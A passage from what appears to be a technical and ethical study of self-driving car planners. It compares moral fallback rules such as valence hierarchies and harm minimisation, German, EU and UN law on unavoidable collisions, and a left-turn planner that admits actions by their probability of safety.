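Accelerating is worse for all four road users and spreads the harm less evenly, as measured by the standard deviation. Yet it has the lower egalitarian cost, because hitting the second pedestrian raises the average harm from 1.45 to 2.69, closer to the harm suffered by the first. The first pedestrian's contribution to the cost then falls from 49 to 24, while the second adds only 17. When the second pedestrian is unhurt, the inequality in their favour is multiplied by a harm of zero, so it adds nothing to the cost.

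De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this rule had worse consequences than the other two and suggest replacing the variance with another measure. Adding the second step of the contractarian rule would also work, since that step would reject any action if another action is better for everyone.

### Claims, valences and moral profiles

In a 2020 article, Evans and colleagues take a different approach, called the *Ethical Valence Theory*. Every road user has a *claim* on the car not to be harmed, which is stronger when the likely injury is more severe. Each also has a *valence*, a rank based on how much importance society attaches to protecting that kind of person. A *moral profile* determines how the car balances claims and valences.

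The theory draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which moral objections come from individuals and do not add up across people. Evans and colleagues also want to allow for passengers' expectation that the car will show them some loyalty. They hope the public will more readily accept a car whose choices match common moral attitudes than one that follows a pure theory.

The example ranking puts young pedestrians first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. It is based on surveys about whom people would spare. The paper acknowledges that the German ethics commission rejects distinctions by age.

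Choosing whom to hit based on a trait can have perverse effects even when the trait seems relevant. In an example borrowed from Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. Hitting the rider with the helmet does less harm but gives riders a reason not to wear one. Hitting the other rider looks like a punishment for riding without a helmet.

The article defines two profiles. Under *risk-averse altruism*, the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless the risk to its own passengers is severe. Under *threshold egoism*, it protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. A risk counts as severe when the difference in velocity exceeds a limit taken from injury statistics. The limit is 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian, 7.78 for a frontal crash, and between 5.56 and 10.56 for crashes from behind or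 from the side.

Evans and colleagues test the profiles on a self-driving car that must hit an oncoming car, a pedestrian or a wall. The young pedestrian has the highest valence. The oncoming car, with one young and one old occupant, comes second, and the self-driving car, with one young and two adult passengers, comes third.

| Collision with | Velocity difference when driving at 15 m/s | Velocity difference when driving at 7.5 m/s | Limit |
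|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car | 23.1 m/s | 14.87 m/s | 7.78 m/s |
| Pedestrian | 14.1 m/s | 5.63 m/s | 6.94 m/s |
| Wall | 14.2 m/s | 6.07 m/s | 7.78 m/s |

At 15 metres per second, every collision exceeds its limit. Under the altruist profile, the car therefore no longer protects the pedestrian and instead minimises the expected harm to its passengers. That harm is 12.64 if it hits the wall, 7.02 if it hits the oncoming car and 2.46 if it hits the pedestrian, so it hits the pedestrian. (The 2.46 comes from a 10 per cent chance of slipping into each of the other two collisions.) Under the egoist profile, the car no longer protects its passengers, because the risk to the pedestrian is severe. It hits the wall, which lowers the pedestrian's expected harm from 12.57 to 1.57.

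At 7.5 metres per second, the choices reverse. Under the altruist profile the car hits the wall, because the impact of 6.07 is now below the frontal limit of 7.78. Under the egoist profile it hits the pedestrian, because 5.63 is below the pedestrian limit of 6.94. The passengers' expected harm is then 1.12 instead of 4.86.

Two different limits cause the reversal, one for each profile. If both impacts were at 7.3 metres per second, which is between the two limits, the car would hit the wall under either profile.

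The profiles' names are misleading at high speed. The egoist car hits a child to spare its passengers a bump, but at 50 kilometres per hour it drives them into a wall. The altruist car accepts small harms to its passengers to protect others, but not large ones. Someone might defend that as a limit on what passengers owe to strangers, but it is hard to see who would want the egoist setting.

The sharp limits are also a problem. A change of a few centimetres per second in an estimated impact speed can shift all the harm from one person to another, and the car's estimates aren't that accurate. Evans and colleagues note that many compromises between the two profiles are possible, including minimising both harms together.

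### The revised rules of 2023

In their 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues combine the valences with the three earlier rules. They add valence weights to the ordinary driving reward and also multiply each person's expected harm by a valence weight in the utilitarian and egalitarian sums. In the two-pedestrian dilemma, a weight of about 2.4 on the pedestrians would change the utilitarian choice, as would a higher vulnerability constant. The weighted sum also departs from the 2020 theory, which ruled out adding up the claims of different people.

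The contractarian rule changes more. It now has three restrictions:

1. The car must continue to obey the traffic code.
2. It must not endanger people who had no part in creating the dilemma.
3. It minimises the largest expected harm, weighted by valence, while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold.

If nobody's harm can be brought below the threshold, the valences determine whose safety comes first.

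The first restriction reverses the group's 2020 position that avoiding harm takes precedence over the traffic code in a dilemma. Evans and colleagues now argue that road users rely on the code to settle conflicting claims in ordinary traffic. If a car stops following it in an emergency, the person it hits can fairly ask why they lost the code's protection, and may take the matter to court.

That is a good reason not to swerve into someone who is driving correctly in their own lane. But as an absolute ban, the first restriction can defeat the purpose of a fallback rule. In the two-pedestrian dilemma, the car is already in the opposite lane, so it may be unable to obey the code for the next half-second whatever it does, and the restriction would then remove every action. It would also forbid crossing a solid line to turn a fatal crash into a minor one, even with nobody on the other side. The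 second restriction is easier to defend because it protects people rather than lane markings, but it too can leave the car with no permitted action.

### Should ethics wait for a dilemma?

All these rules assume that the car can drive without ethical trade-offs until no safe action is left. Evans and colleagues defended this assumption in 2023 by arguing that the car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once in normal driving. These claims conflict only when protecting one person endangers another, as in an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre.

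This is convincing if outcomes are certain. Repeatedly removing colliding actions then keeps the car from creating its own dilemmas, and the ethical rule applies only when someone else does something unexpected. But real actions have varying probabilities of causing a collision, so someone has to decide how high that probability must be before an action counts as colliding.

Goodall's main example shows how much depends on that decision. A bus veers into the car's lane on a narrow bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past works only if the bus swerves back, which is unlikely, and otherwise leads to a worse crash than the head-on one. Suppose the bus has a 10 per cent chance of swerving back, the head-on crash has a severity of 5 and the failed attempt 8. The expected severity is then 5 for the head-on crash and 7.2 for trying to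 squeeze past.

The car's choice depends on which actions the planner removes, a technical setting that has nothing to do with Mill or Rawls. If the planner removes only actions that are certain to collide, squeezing past is the only action left. The ethical rule doesn't apply, so the car squeezes past without comparing the severities. If the planner removes every action that might collide, none is left, and the utilitarian rule chooses the head-on crash.

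Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, raises a more general objection. In the *trolley problem*, a bystander must choose whether a runaway trolley kills five people or one, and knows exactly what each choice will do. Roff argues that a self-driving car is never in that position, because it makes a long series of decisions from incomplete sensor data. The likely model is a partially observable MDP, in which the planner has only a probability for each state it might be in. Engineers then make the important moral choices when they build objectives and trade-offs into the value function.

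On this view, a rule for when no action is admissible governs the least important part of the car's behaviour. The car would also never be certain that no action was admissible. De Moura and colleagues avoid this problem only by giving their planner everyone's exact position.

Roff also argues that a car would need hundreds or thousands of practice dilemmas to learn the right response, and that someone would first have to define what is right. The need for practice applies to learned policies but not to the AVEthics rules, which a programmer writes explicitly and which already average over uncertain outcomes. Her point about defining what is right applies to both.

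Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that idealised trolley cases can reveal which features of an action matter morally, just as physicists learn about real gases from a law that holds exactly only for ideal ones. Under uncertainty, a planner must also weigh possible outcomes, but it can't maximise expected utility until someone has decided what counts as utility.

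In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, in which case the motorcycle kills the pedestrians, or it can save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who dies. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to hit the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake, because there is a moral difference between killing people and letting them die.

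Exclusion gives the same answer. Braking remains admissible because it causes no collision involving the car, while hitting the motorcyclist is removed. A planner that removes its own collisions therefore distinguishes doing harm from allowing it, whether or not its designers intended this. This is one reason to treat exclusion as more than an extreme penalty.

Keeling defends trolley cases, but not as a crash program. He accepts a "decisive objection" to algorithms that take such a case as input and return the permitted actions, because they assume knowledge that the car won't have, such as how many people are involved and their chances of survival. They also rely on explicit rules, while driving software commonly uses neural networks. He would instead use the principles to guide engineers during design. The first part of this objection also applies to the AVEthics formulas, which need an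 expected harm for every road user within half a second.

Keeling's argument also counts against a sharp switch. If the severity of an injury matters when a collision is certain, it also matters when the probability of a collision is one half. Keeling says that the car's utility function should track the same features with or without risk.

### Ethical choices in ordinary driving

Some conflicts involve no imminent collision. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles and showed them a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line prohibited overtaking, but the opposite lane was empty and the passenger was on the way to an important meeting.

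Only one expert, a specialist in law, explicitly said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, for reasons including the cyclist's discomfort at having a car close behind, other drivers' frustration, and the risks and emissions caused by disrupted traffic. Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. The car should act pragmatically where strict obedience to the law would sacrifice comfort, efficiency or the environment, provided safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, and departures from it need a justification and clear limits.

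Eighteen experts, mostly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, can't settle what a car ought to do, and they were mainly asked to predict what would happen. But the cyclist example shows a choice that an emergency rule doesn't cover. Staying behind the cyclist is safe, so the set of admissible actions is never empty and the AVEthics rules never apply. Whether the car overtakes depends on the penalty for entering the opposite lane compared with the reward for progress. By setting those weights, de Moura and colleagues also decided how much a passenger's time matters compared with a traffic rule.

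Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, built a planner that distributes risk at every moment. It generates many possible trajectories and calculates a risk for each road user on each one, as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. If a trajectory is acceptable, its cost is the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost. The risk cost combines four principles:

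$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

J_B is the average risk over all road users, and J_E is the average difference in risk between two of them. J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. J_R reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, though never to zero.

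Suppose the car is passing between a lorry and a cyclist. If it moves towards the lorry, its passengers' risk rises from 1 to 2 in some small unit, and the cyclist's falls from 10 to 5. The average risk falls from 5.5 to 3.5 and the difference from 9 to 3, so both principles favour moving over. The AVEthics planner of 2020 doesn't favour the cyclist in this way, because its proximity cost treats a lorry and a cyclist alike and its ethical rules don't apply when no collision is imminent.

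The Munich formula also avoids the worst result of the egalitarian rule. In the third AVEthics case, the expected harms to two road users differ on average by 2.40 if the car keeps its speed and by 2.87 if it accelerates into both pedestrians. Keeping speed also gives the lower average harm.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own passengers' risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran each in 2,000 simulated scenarios and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner's passengers faced risks similar to those of the selfish planner's, while the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower. The simulated accidents are weaker evidence for the ethical planner, because the harm to people outside the car was about the same as under the selfish planner,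 although there were few accidents to compare. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility principle. The other principles had equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues offer only as an example.

A learned planner can include ethical costs at every step too. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a car to maximise its driving reward while keeping its discounted total of ethical risk below a limit. The risk again combines the probability and severity of collisions. During training, the program adjusts the weight on this risk according to how far the risk exceeds the limit, and replays rare dangerous situations more often so that the car learns from them. They argue that focusing on extreme dilemmas obscures everyday choices such as following distance. But a limit on average risk doesn't remove any particular action,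 so their planner lacks the guarantee that exclusion is meant to provide.

The Munich planner still excludes any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, provided a valid alternative exists. When it finds no valid trajectory, it ignores comfort and mobility and minimises only the risk cost. It therefore still switches objectives in an emergency, and society still has to choose the risk threshold and the weights. But the planner uses the same risk principles in ordinary driving, so an emergency doesn't change how it compares one person's safety with another's.

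This suggests that a planner like AVEthics should always consider probability, severity and physical vulnerability, and exclude only actions whose risk is too high. But putting social valences into the everyday reward, as the 2023 chapter proposes, could make a car leave more room for a child than for an adult because of a ranking based on opinion surveys. If children need more room because they move less predictably or suffer worse injuries, the collision probability and the harm measure can account for that directly.

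## German and European law on unavoidable harm

German law limits the fallback rules a manufacturer can use in a driverless car. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so by braking or steering safely, and it must put human life before property. When every option endangers someone's life, the software may not weigh people by age or any other personal characteristic. The law is less clear on whether the software may consider how many people each option endangers.

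These rules began as twenty ethical rules that the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), fourteen experts led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, proposed to the German transport minister. Parliament made some of them law in 2021 by adding section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), contains the proposed wording and the official reasons, and the Library of Congress (2021) lists the same main duties in its summary of the Act. An ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), adds technical detail. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving driverless systems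 throughout the EU but lets member states regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic.

### Actions the law removes

The Ethics Commission wanted designers to build cars so that critical situations "do not arise in the first place". For a planner, this means removing actions that lead to unsafe states as well as those that cause an immediate collision.

The German ordinance is more exact and requires the car to avoid a collision with another person whenever it can do so by emergency braking, or by an evasive manoeuvre that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. As long as such an option exists, the planner may not choose an action that causes a collision, however much time it would save. The EU regulation likewise requires braking or steering to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions.

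This duty depends on what the car can physically do, not on the actions the planner lists. If the AVEthics planner declared a dilemma only because its list did not include hard braking, the ordinance would require the car to brake harder.

Both texts normally limit acceleration and braking to 2.4 metres per second squared for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, but allow more in an emergency. A bus travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) needs 41 metres to stop at that rate and 14 metres at 7 metres per second squared. If the planner calculates its safe set assuming braking at the ordinary limit, the bus has 27 metres in reserve when someone does something unexpected.

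The ordinance fixes part of the prediction model by requiring the car to forecast how others will move on the assumption that moving vehicles can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 14 metres per second, and the front car brakes that hard. It stops in 9.8 metres. If the car behind reacts after half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 21 metres, so any gap below 11.2 metres is unsafe. Without a limit on the front car's braking, the planner would have to allow for that car stopping instantly.

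At junctions and pedestrian crossings, the ordinance also requires the calculated time to impact with anyone who has the right of way to be more than three seconds. Manufacturers may use a different figure only if they justify and document it. A planner that checks for collisions only two seconds ahead, as the AVEthics planner normally did, can't enforce that margin.

German law also removes illegal manoeuvres from the car's options, whereas the AVEthics planner only penalised them. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a "minimal risk state", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. The official reasons in the Bundestag bill discuss a case like the delivery van in our first example: an obstacle blocks the lane, and a solid line forbids going round it. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and pass. The driverless car instead proposes a manoeuvre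 to a *technical supervisor*, a person outside the vehicle who can approve it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must stop safely.

The law can also keep the car out of difficult states. German authorities approve driverless cars only for defined operating areas, and the official reasons suggest that roads with ungated level crossings might not qualify.

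None of these rules requires zero risk, which would leave the planner with no actions. The EU regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. The German ordinance requires tests that can show the car is safer than human drivers. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the detailed acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. An engineer therefore has to propose how safe an individual action must be before the planner may use it, and the approval authority has to assess the result.

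### People before property

When some harm is unavoidable, Section 1e requires the car to take into account the importance of whatever it might damage, with human life as the highest priority. In its seventh rule, the Ethics Commission had asked for programs that accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. It also wanted highly developed animals to take priority over ordinary property. This ranking is lexicographic, like putting safety before reward.

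A planner that excludes all collisions alike can violate this order. Suppose it allows only actions with at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a collision. Steering past a pedestrian has a 4 per cent chance of hitting them. Scraping along an empty parked van is a certain collision but would hurt nobody. The planner rules out the scrape and takes the 4 per cent risk to the pedestrian. To prevent this, the designer should calculate the probability of injuring people separately from the probability of damaging property.

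Applied strictly, this order has the same drawback as putting safety before reward, since the car would scrape the van to avoid even the tiniest risk to the pedestrian. The ordinance requires a "weighing of risks" across all the interests at stake, which suggests a less rigid rule, but it does not specify how much weight each interest should get.

The Ethics Commission recognised that a fixed order could have bad results. Damage to property might cause an oil spill from a road tanker or a power failure across a large city, and people could be hurt later. The Commission adopted the order anyway because existing technology could follow it and it was expected to prevent the most harm in most cases. That is sensible for a car with half a second to react, but the designer of a planner for fuel tankers should still treat hitting another tanker as a danger to people.

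### Passengers and people outside the car

The EU regulation forbids the car from prioritising the lives of people inside it over the lives of people outside it. The German ordinance contains much the same rule. When lives are at stake, the car therefore may not lawfully fall back on a planner that minimises only its passengers' risk.

Both of Evans and colleagues' moral profiles conflict with this rule, because each puts the passengers first at one of the two speeds tested. The conflict is clearer for the altruist car, which puts them first at the higher speed. The egoist car puts them first at the lower speed, where the impact may not endanger the pedestrian's life. Minimising total harm is more compatible with this rule, because it counts harm inside and outside the car equally.

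The Ethics Commission did not want to require passengers to sacrifice themselves for others either. It described a car on a hillside road that can either hit children playing ahead or drive over a cliff, and argued that the state can't impose a duty on the person in the car to die. But its ninth rule forbids people who take part in creating traffic risks from sacrificing those who do not. If the children count as uninvolved and a programmer writes both principles as hard restrictions, the planner removes both actions and has none left.

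### Age and other forbidden inputs

The clearest provision bans weighing people by personal characteristics. It appears in the Ethics Commission's ninth rule, in section 1e and in the EU regulation. The official reasons for the German Act give age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples. In the TUM interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge considers a car that must hit either a child or an older person. He rejects any choice based on age because human dignity is inviolable.

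The German rule restricts the information that a planner's fallback rule may use, whatever action it selects. The valence hierarchy of Evans and colleagues violates this restriction by putting young pedestrians first. They noted that the German rule would seem to allow only categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

Under the EU regulation, the car's strategy "should" also take account of how vulnerable the road users are. De Moura and colleagues use a single vulnerability constant in their simulations, which fits poorly with that provision. Geisslinger and colleagues use separate injury curves for vehicle occupants and unprotected road users, which fits better. A third curve for frail or elderly pedestrians would probably not be allowed in Germany, even if it predicted injuries more accurately, because it would weigh people by physical constitution.

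The ban in section 1e and the EU regulation applies only when the car can't avoid endangering one life or another. In ordinary traffic, a car may slow down for children, and the ordinance expressly requires suitable speeds near schools. But if a planner uses one reward function everywhere, a weight for children would also affect its choice in a dilemma, where the ban applies. A separate fallback rule for these cases makes it easier to leave age out.

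The ban applies when life is in danger, even if no collision is certain. It could therefore apply before the AVEthics planner would classify the situation as a dilemma, for instance when each available action has a 30 per cent chance of killing a different person.

### Counting the victims

The Ethics Commission addressed whether a car may hit one person instead of two. It said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but prohibited offsetting victims against one another.

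The commission justified such programming by arguing that nobody can tell beforehand who will be in a future crash, so a rule that reduces everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it eventually harms. It compared this with compulsory vaccination. If passengers and pedestrians each face a risk of 10 in a million, a program that lowers both risks to 6 passes this test. One that lowers the passengers' risk to 1 and raises the pedestrians' to 11 fails, although the risks total 12 in both cases. The test applies to the policy as a whole, so no planner can check it by evaluating a single dilemma.

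The commission would not let a car sacrifice one person to save several others when the potential victims are identifiable. It followed a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on the Aviation Security Act, rejected sacrificing innocent people to save others. The commission thought the answer might differ if everyone involved was already in imminent danger. Saving as many people as possible seemed reasonable in that case, but the members did not fully agree and called for further study.

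This distinction depends on who was already in danger before the car acted, but the AVEthics formulas compare only the harm from each action. Emergency braking in the current lane would be a workable baseline. The planner could then remove any fallback action that endangers the life of someone whom braking would have spared, and minimise harm among the remaining actions.

Parliament did not write the ban on offsetting victims into section 1e. The law firm CMS's guide, *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, notes that the law does not explicitly prohibit "quantitative assessments". *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The EU regulation requires the car to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users, which sounds closer to minimising total harm.

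A manufacturer would still be unwise to treat this omission as permission. The official reasons for the Act state that any rule for dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life under the German constitution. They also explain that the wording is general because no list of specific dilemmas could be complete.

### Three fallback rules in one street

Suppose a car comes round a bend and two adults are in its lane, too close for it to stop. If it brakes in its lane, it hits both, with an expected harm of 4 each. If it brakes and swerves, it hits a 75-year-old sitting outside a café, with an expected harm of 6. Every collision would endanger life, and no other action is available.

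| Fallback rule | What the car does | Legal assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people in order of age group | Brakes in its lane, because older pedestrians rank above adults | Unlawful, because it uses age |
| Minimise total harm | Swerves into the café, for a total of 6 instead of 8 | Contrary to the German ethics rules; not expressly covered by section 1e |
| Brake in lane | Hits the two adults at reduced speed | Probably lawful here |

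The age-based rule and plain braking choose the same action, but only the age-based rule is unlawful. An inspector who watched this one crash couldn't tell them apart without reading the software or repeating the test with the ages swapped.

Swerving to minimise total harm sacrifices a person who had no part in the danger. The ordinance doesn't require this, because its duty to evade covers only manoeuvres that endanger nobody. If the car could steer within its lane and hit only one of the two adults, the objection to minimising harm would be much weaker, since both were already in danger.

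Braking in lane uses no personal data and doesn't move the danger to anyone new, but it isn't lawful in every situation. If the next lane is empty and the car can reach it safely, the car must steer there. If an empty parked van is within reach and hitting it would not seriously endanger the passengers, the priority of life over property favours hitting the van. Braking in lane is therefore a good last resort when the planner has found neither a safe way round nor a crash that hurts nobody.

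### Excluding every collision in a car park

EU law now comes close to pure exclusion for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for these systems, including that they avoid "all collisions" with road users or obstacles in the direction of driving that are on the car's path, cross it or cut in.

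That is feasible only because the car can drive slowly. The absolute limit is 30 kilometres per hour, and the manufacturer has to set a suitable maximum for the car park. At 30 kilometres per hour, a car that reacts after half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop. If a child could step out from behind a pillar 2 metres ahead, the car could approach at no more than about 10 kilometres per hour.

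The approval tests include objects behind curves and at both ends of ramps, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Even with these tests, removing collision-causing actions can protect only people whom the sensors detect.

### The United Nations rules of 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a tracker of vehicle rules, lists as number 185.

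The UNECE rules require the manufacturer to prove that the whole system is safe. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer needs a safety management system and a *safety case*, a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the technical regulation requires virtual, track and road tests, as well as monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

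A convincing safety case for a planner based on exclusion would have to cover the choice of admissible actions, the length of the forecast and the fallback rule. The AVEthics run that ended in a collision with a wall would be evidence against that planner's two-second forecast.

### The French committee's advice

The French national pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) considered dilemmas in *Ethical Issues Regarding "Autonomous Vehicles"* (2021) but made no specific recommendation on them. It objected to saying that a car makes a "decision to kill", since the car only executes algorithms that its designers defined in advance. It also doubted that any program could cover every situation on the road.

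The committee listed five possibilities, which a designer or legislator could combine:

- ban automated vehicles from some areas
- give them separate lanes
- let the program choose at random
- write explicit rules for dilemmas and put them into legislation
- give dilemmas no special treatment in the software

Bans and separate lanes reduce the number of dilemma states the car can reach. If those states get no special treatment, the ordinary reward function determines which crash the car chooses, so in Germany that function would have to satisfy section 1e.

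A random choice uses no personal characteristics, but the other legal rules still apply. A car that chose at random between hitting a pedestrian and hitting an empty van would violate the priority of human life over property. Randomness could be lawful only among the actions that remain after the planner has applied those rules, for example when two people face the same danger and the car can't brake in time or avoid one without hitting the other.

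## A left-turn planner that admits actions by their probability of safety

Approval rules in Germany and the EU leave the manufacturer to propose how safe an action must be before a planner may use it. For a car turning left at a junction without traffic lights, Bouton and colleagues let the planner use an action only if the car would still have a better than 99.99 per cent chance of completing the turn without a collision. A learning algorithm then looks for the fastest way through the junction using only those actions.

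### The junction

The self-driving car follows a fixed path through the junction and controls only its speed. At each step it can brake at 4 or 2 metres per second squared, hold its speed, or accelerate at 2. With hard braking, it can stop from 8 metres per second within 8 metres, whereas the car in the AVEthics dilemma runs would have needed 32 metres.

Another car arrives from the left or the right and either goes straight on or turns. It yields to pedestrians, gives way when turning left and otherwise follows a standard model of how drivers keep their distance, with a random change in acceleration at every step. A pedestrian may use any of three crossings and walks at 1 metre per second on average, but may stop or double that speed from one step to the next. If the other car or the pedestrian is absent, there is a 70 per cent chance that one appears at the next step.

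Unlike the AVEthics state, this planner's state includes the position, speed, lane and route of everyone involved, so the other car can react to both the pedestrian and the self-driving car. But a real car would have to estimate the routes, including whether an approaching driver is about to turn, and Bouton and colleagues leave that problem to later work.

### From probabilities to admissible actions

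As in the small road example, value iteration first calculates how safe each action is. Let P(s,a) be the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without a collision if the car takes action a in state s. The update is

$$P_{k+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} P_k(s',a')$$

The goal is a point 20 metres beyond the junction. The calculation starts with a probability of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and collisions stay at 0. After k rounds it gives the highest probability of arriving safely within k steps. If the program stops too early, this probability is too low, so the planner rejects some actions it could have allowed. Stopping the earlier calculation of never colliding too soon is more dangerous, because its probability is then too high and the planner can allow unsafe actions.

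The admissible set then contains every action above the threshold:

$$A_{\text{adm}}(s) = \{a : P(s,a) > 0.9999\}$$

If no action qualifies, for instance because the oncoming car has sped up, the planner takes the one with the highest P.

Waiting forever counts as a failure in this calculation, but the car may still wait at any given step, because P is calculated assuming the car will behave as well as possible afterwards. Therefore only the reward, not the admissible sets, makes the car set off.

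To run value iteration, Bouton and colleagues divide positions into steps of 2 metres and the cars' speeds into steps of 2 metres per second. This gives 204 states for the self-driving car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. Combining the two cars gives about 162,000 states, and adding the pedestrian gives more than 23 million. They solve only the two smaller problems, one with the other car and one with the pedestrian. When both are present, an action is admissible if it is admissible in both problems.

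This shortcut weakens the guarantee. Even if the same later behaviour is safest for both road users, a risk of up to 0.0001 from each can add up to almost 0.0002. The safest later behaviour may also differ between them. Suppose the car is entering the junction, and holding its speed is safe with respect to the other car if followed by acceleration, and with respect to the pedestrian if followed by braking. The planner admits the action, although the car can't accelerate and brake at the same time.

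If the two sets have no action in common, the planner brakes hard. Bouton and colleagues say this is always safe in their scenario. On a real road, a car that stops halfway through a left turn may be blocking another lane.

The planner's fallback, which is to choose the action with the highest probability of safety, also doesn't distinguish between crashes. Once a collision is certain, that probability is 0 for every action, so the fallback gives no preference between hitting a wall and hitting a pedestrian. The planner would still need a measure of harm for that case.

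### Learning within the admissible set

The learner is a small neural network trained by Q-learning for a million steps. It usually takes the admissible action with the highest estimated value and occasionally tries a random admissible one, so it avoids dangerous actions during training as well as afterwards. In the scenario with both road users, it had no collisions during training.

The pseudocode restricts the actions the car takes, but the paper's Bellman equation takes its maximum over all actions. If the program does the same, the planner's estimates depend partly on the network's untested predictions for actions the car is never allowed to take, which could make them less accurate. The maximum in the update should cover only permitted actions, as Kalweit and colleagues showed with their two roads.

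Bouton and colleagues compared this restricted learner with three other policies:

- a learner that could use every action but received a penalty for collisions
- a set of hand-written rules similar to those the other car follows
- a policy that picked admissible actions at random, as a test of the admissible sets themselves

They simulated each policy 10,000 times in each of three scenarios.

| Policy | Pedestrian only | Other car only | Both |
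|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted learner | 0.00%, 17.24 steps | 0.00%, 22.44 steps | 0.00%, 28.47 steps |
| Penalised learner | 0.63%, 22.71 steps | 0.20%, 14.80 steps | 0.96%, 22.16 steps |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.83 steps | 2.18%, 26.62 steps | 3.62%, 42.05 steps |
| Random admissible actions | 0.00%, 77.06 steps | 0.00%, 76.28 steps | 0.00%, 87.30 steps |

The percentages are collision rates, and the steps are the average time to reach the goal. With both road users present, the penalised learner crashed 96 times and the hand-written rules crashed 362 times. The restricted learner never crashed, but it took 28 per cent longer than the penalised one, and 52 per cent longer when only the other car was present.

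With only a pedestrian in the scene, the restricted learner was safer and faster than the penalised one. A penalty doesn't rule out any policy, so the penalised learner could have found this better policy but didn't. Excluding actions helped here partly by making the learner's task easier, as it did in the lane-keeping and quadrotor experiments.

### Why a penalty of 5 kept the car parked

The penalised learner received 1 point for reaching the goal. Bouton and colleagues tried collision penalties from 1 to 5 and per-step penalties of up to 0.05. A collision penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy among those that were no slower on average than choosing admissible actions at random. With a collision penalty of 5, the car stayed at its starting point.

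An exact planner would not have stayed there. If we ignore discounting and the cost of each step, a turn with collision probability p is worth (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p, so turning is better than not moving when p is below about 17 per cent. The restricted learner's results show that far safer turns were possible. The penalised learner probably crashed so often at first that it learned not to move, which is why Knox and colleagues objected to heavy penalties early in training.

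A penalty of 5 is also far too small to enforce the 0.9999 standard. With that penalty, a car that collides loses 6 points, including the missed reward for arriving. If each step reduces the return by 0.05, the planner will accept up to 0.05/6, or about 0.8 per cent, more collision risk to save one step. The penalty would have to be about 500 to stop it from accepting an extra risk of 0.01 per cent for the same saving. By the penalty theorem, a finite penalty is enough when outcomes are certain, but this learner stopped driving at a penalty of 5, about a hundredth of what it needed.

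The comparison is therefore a little unfair to penalties in principle, because none of the penalties tested expressed the same safety standard, but it fairly reflects what a designer faces when tuning them. Bouton and colleagues varied the penalties for collisions and for each step, and the restricted learner still reached combinations of speed and safety that the penalised one did not.

### What the threshold guarantees

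Bouton and colleagues conclude that the guarantee still holds for a policy trained using only admissible actions, which would mean a collision risk below 0.01 per cent for the whole turn. But P(s,a) is the probability of safety if the car behaves as safely as possible after action a. The learner can instead take a little more risk at each step, and the total can exceed the limit, as it did for the car on the road with ten stretches.

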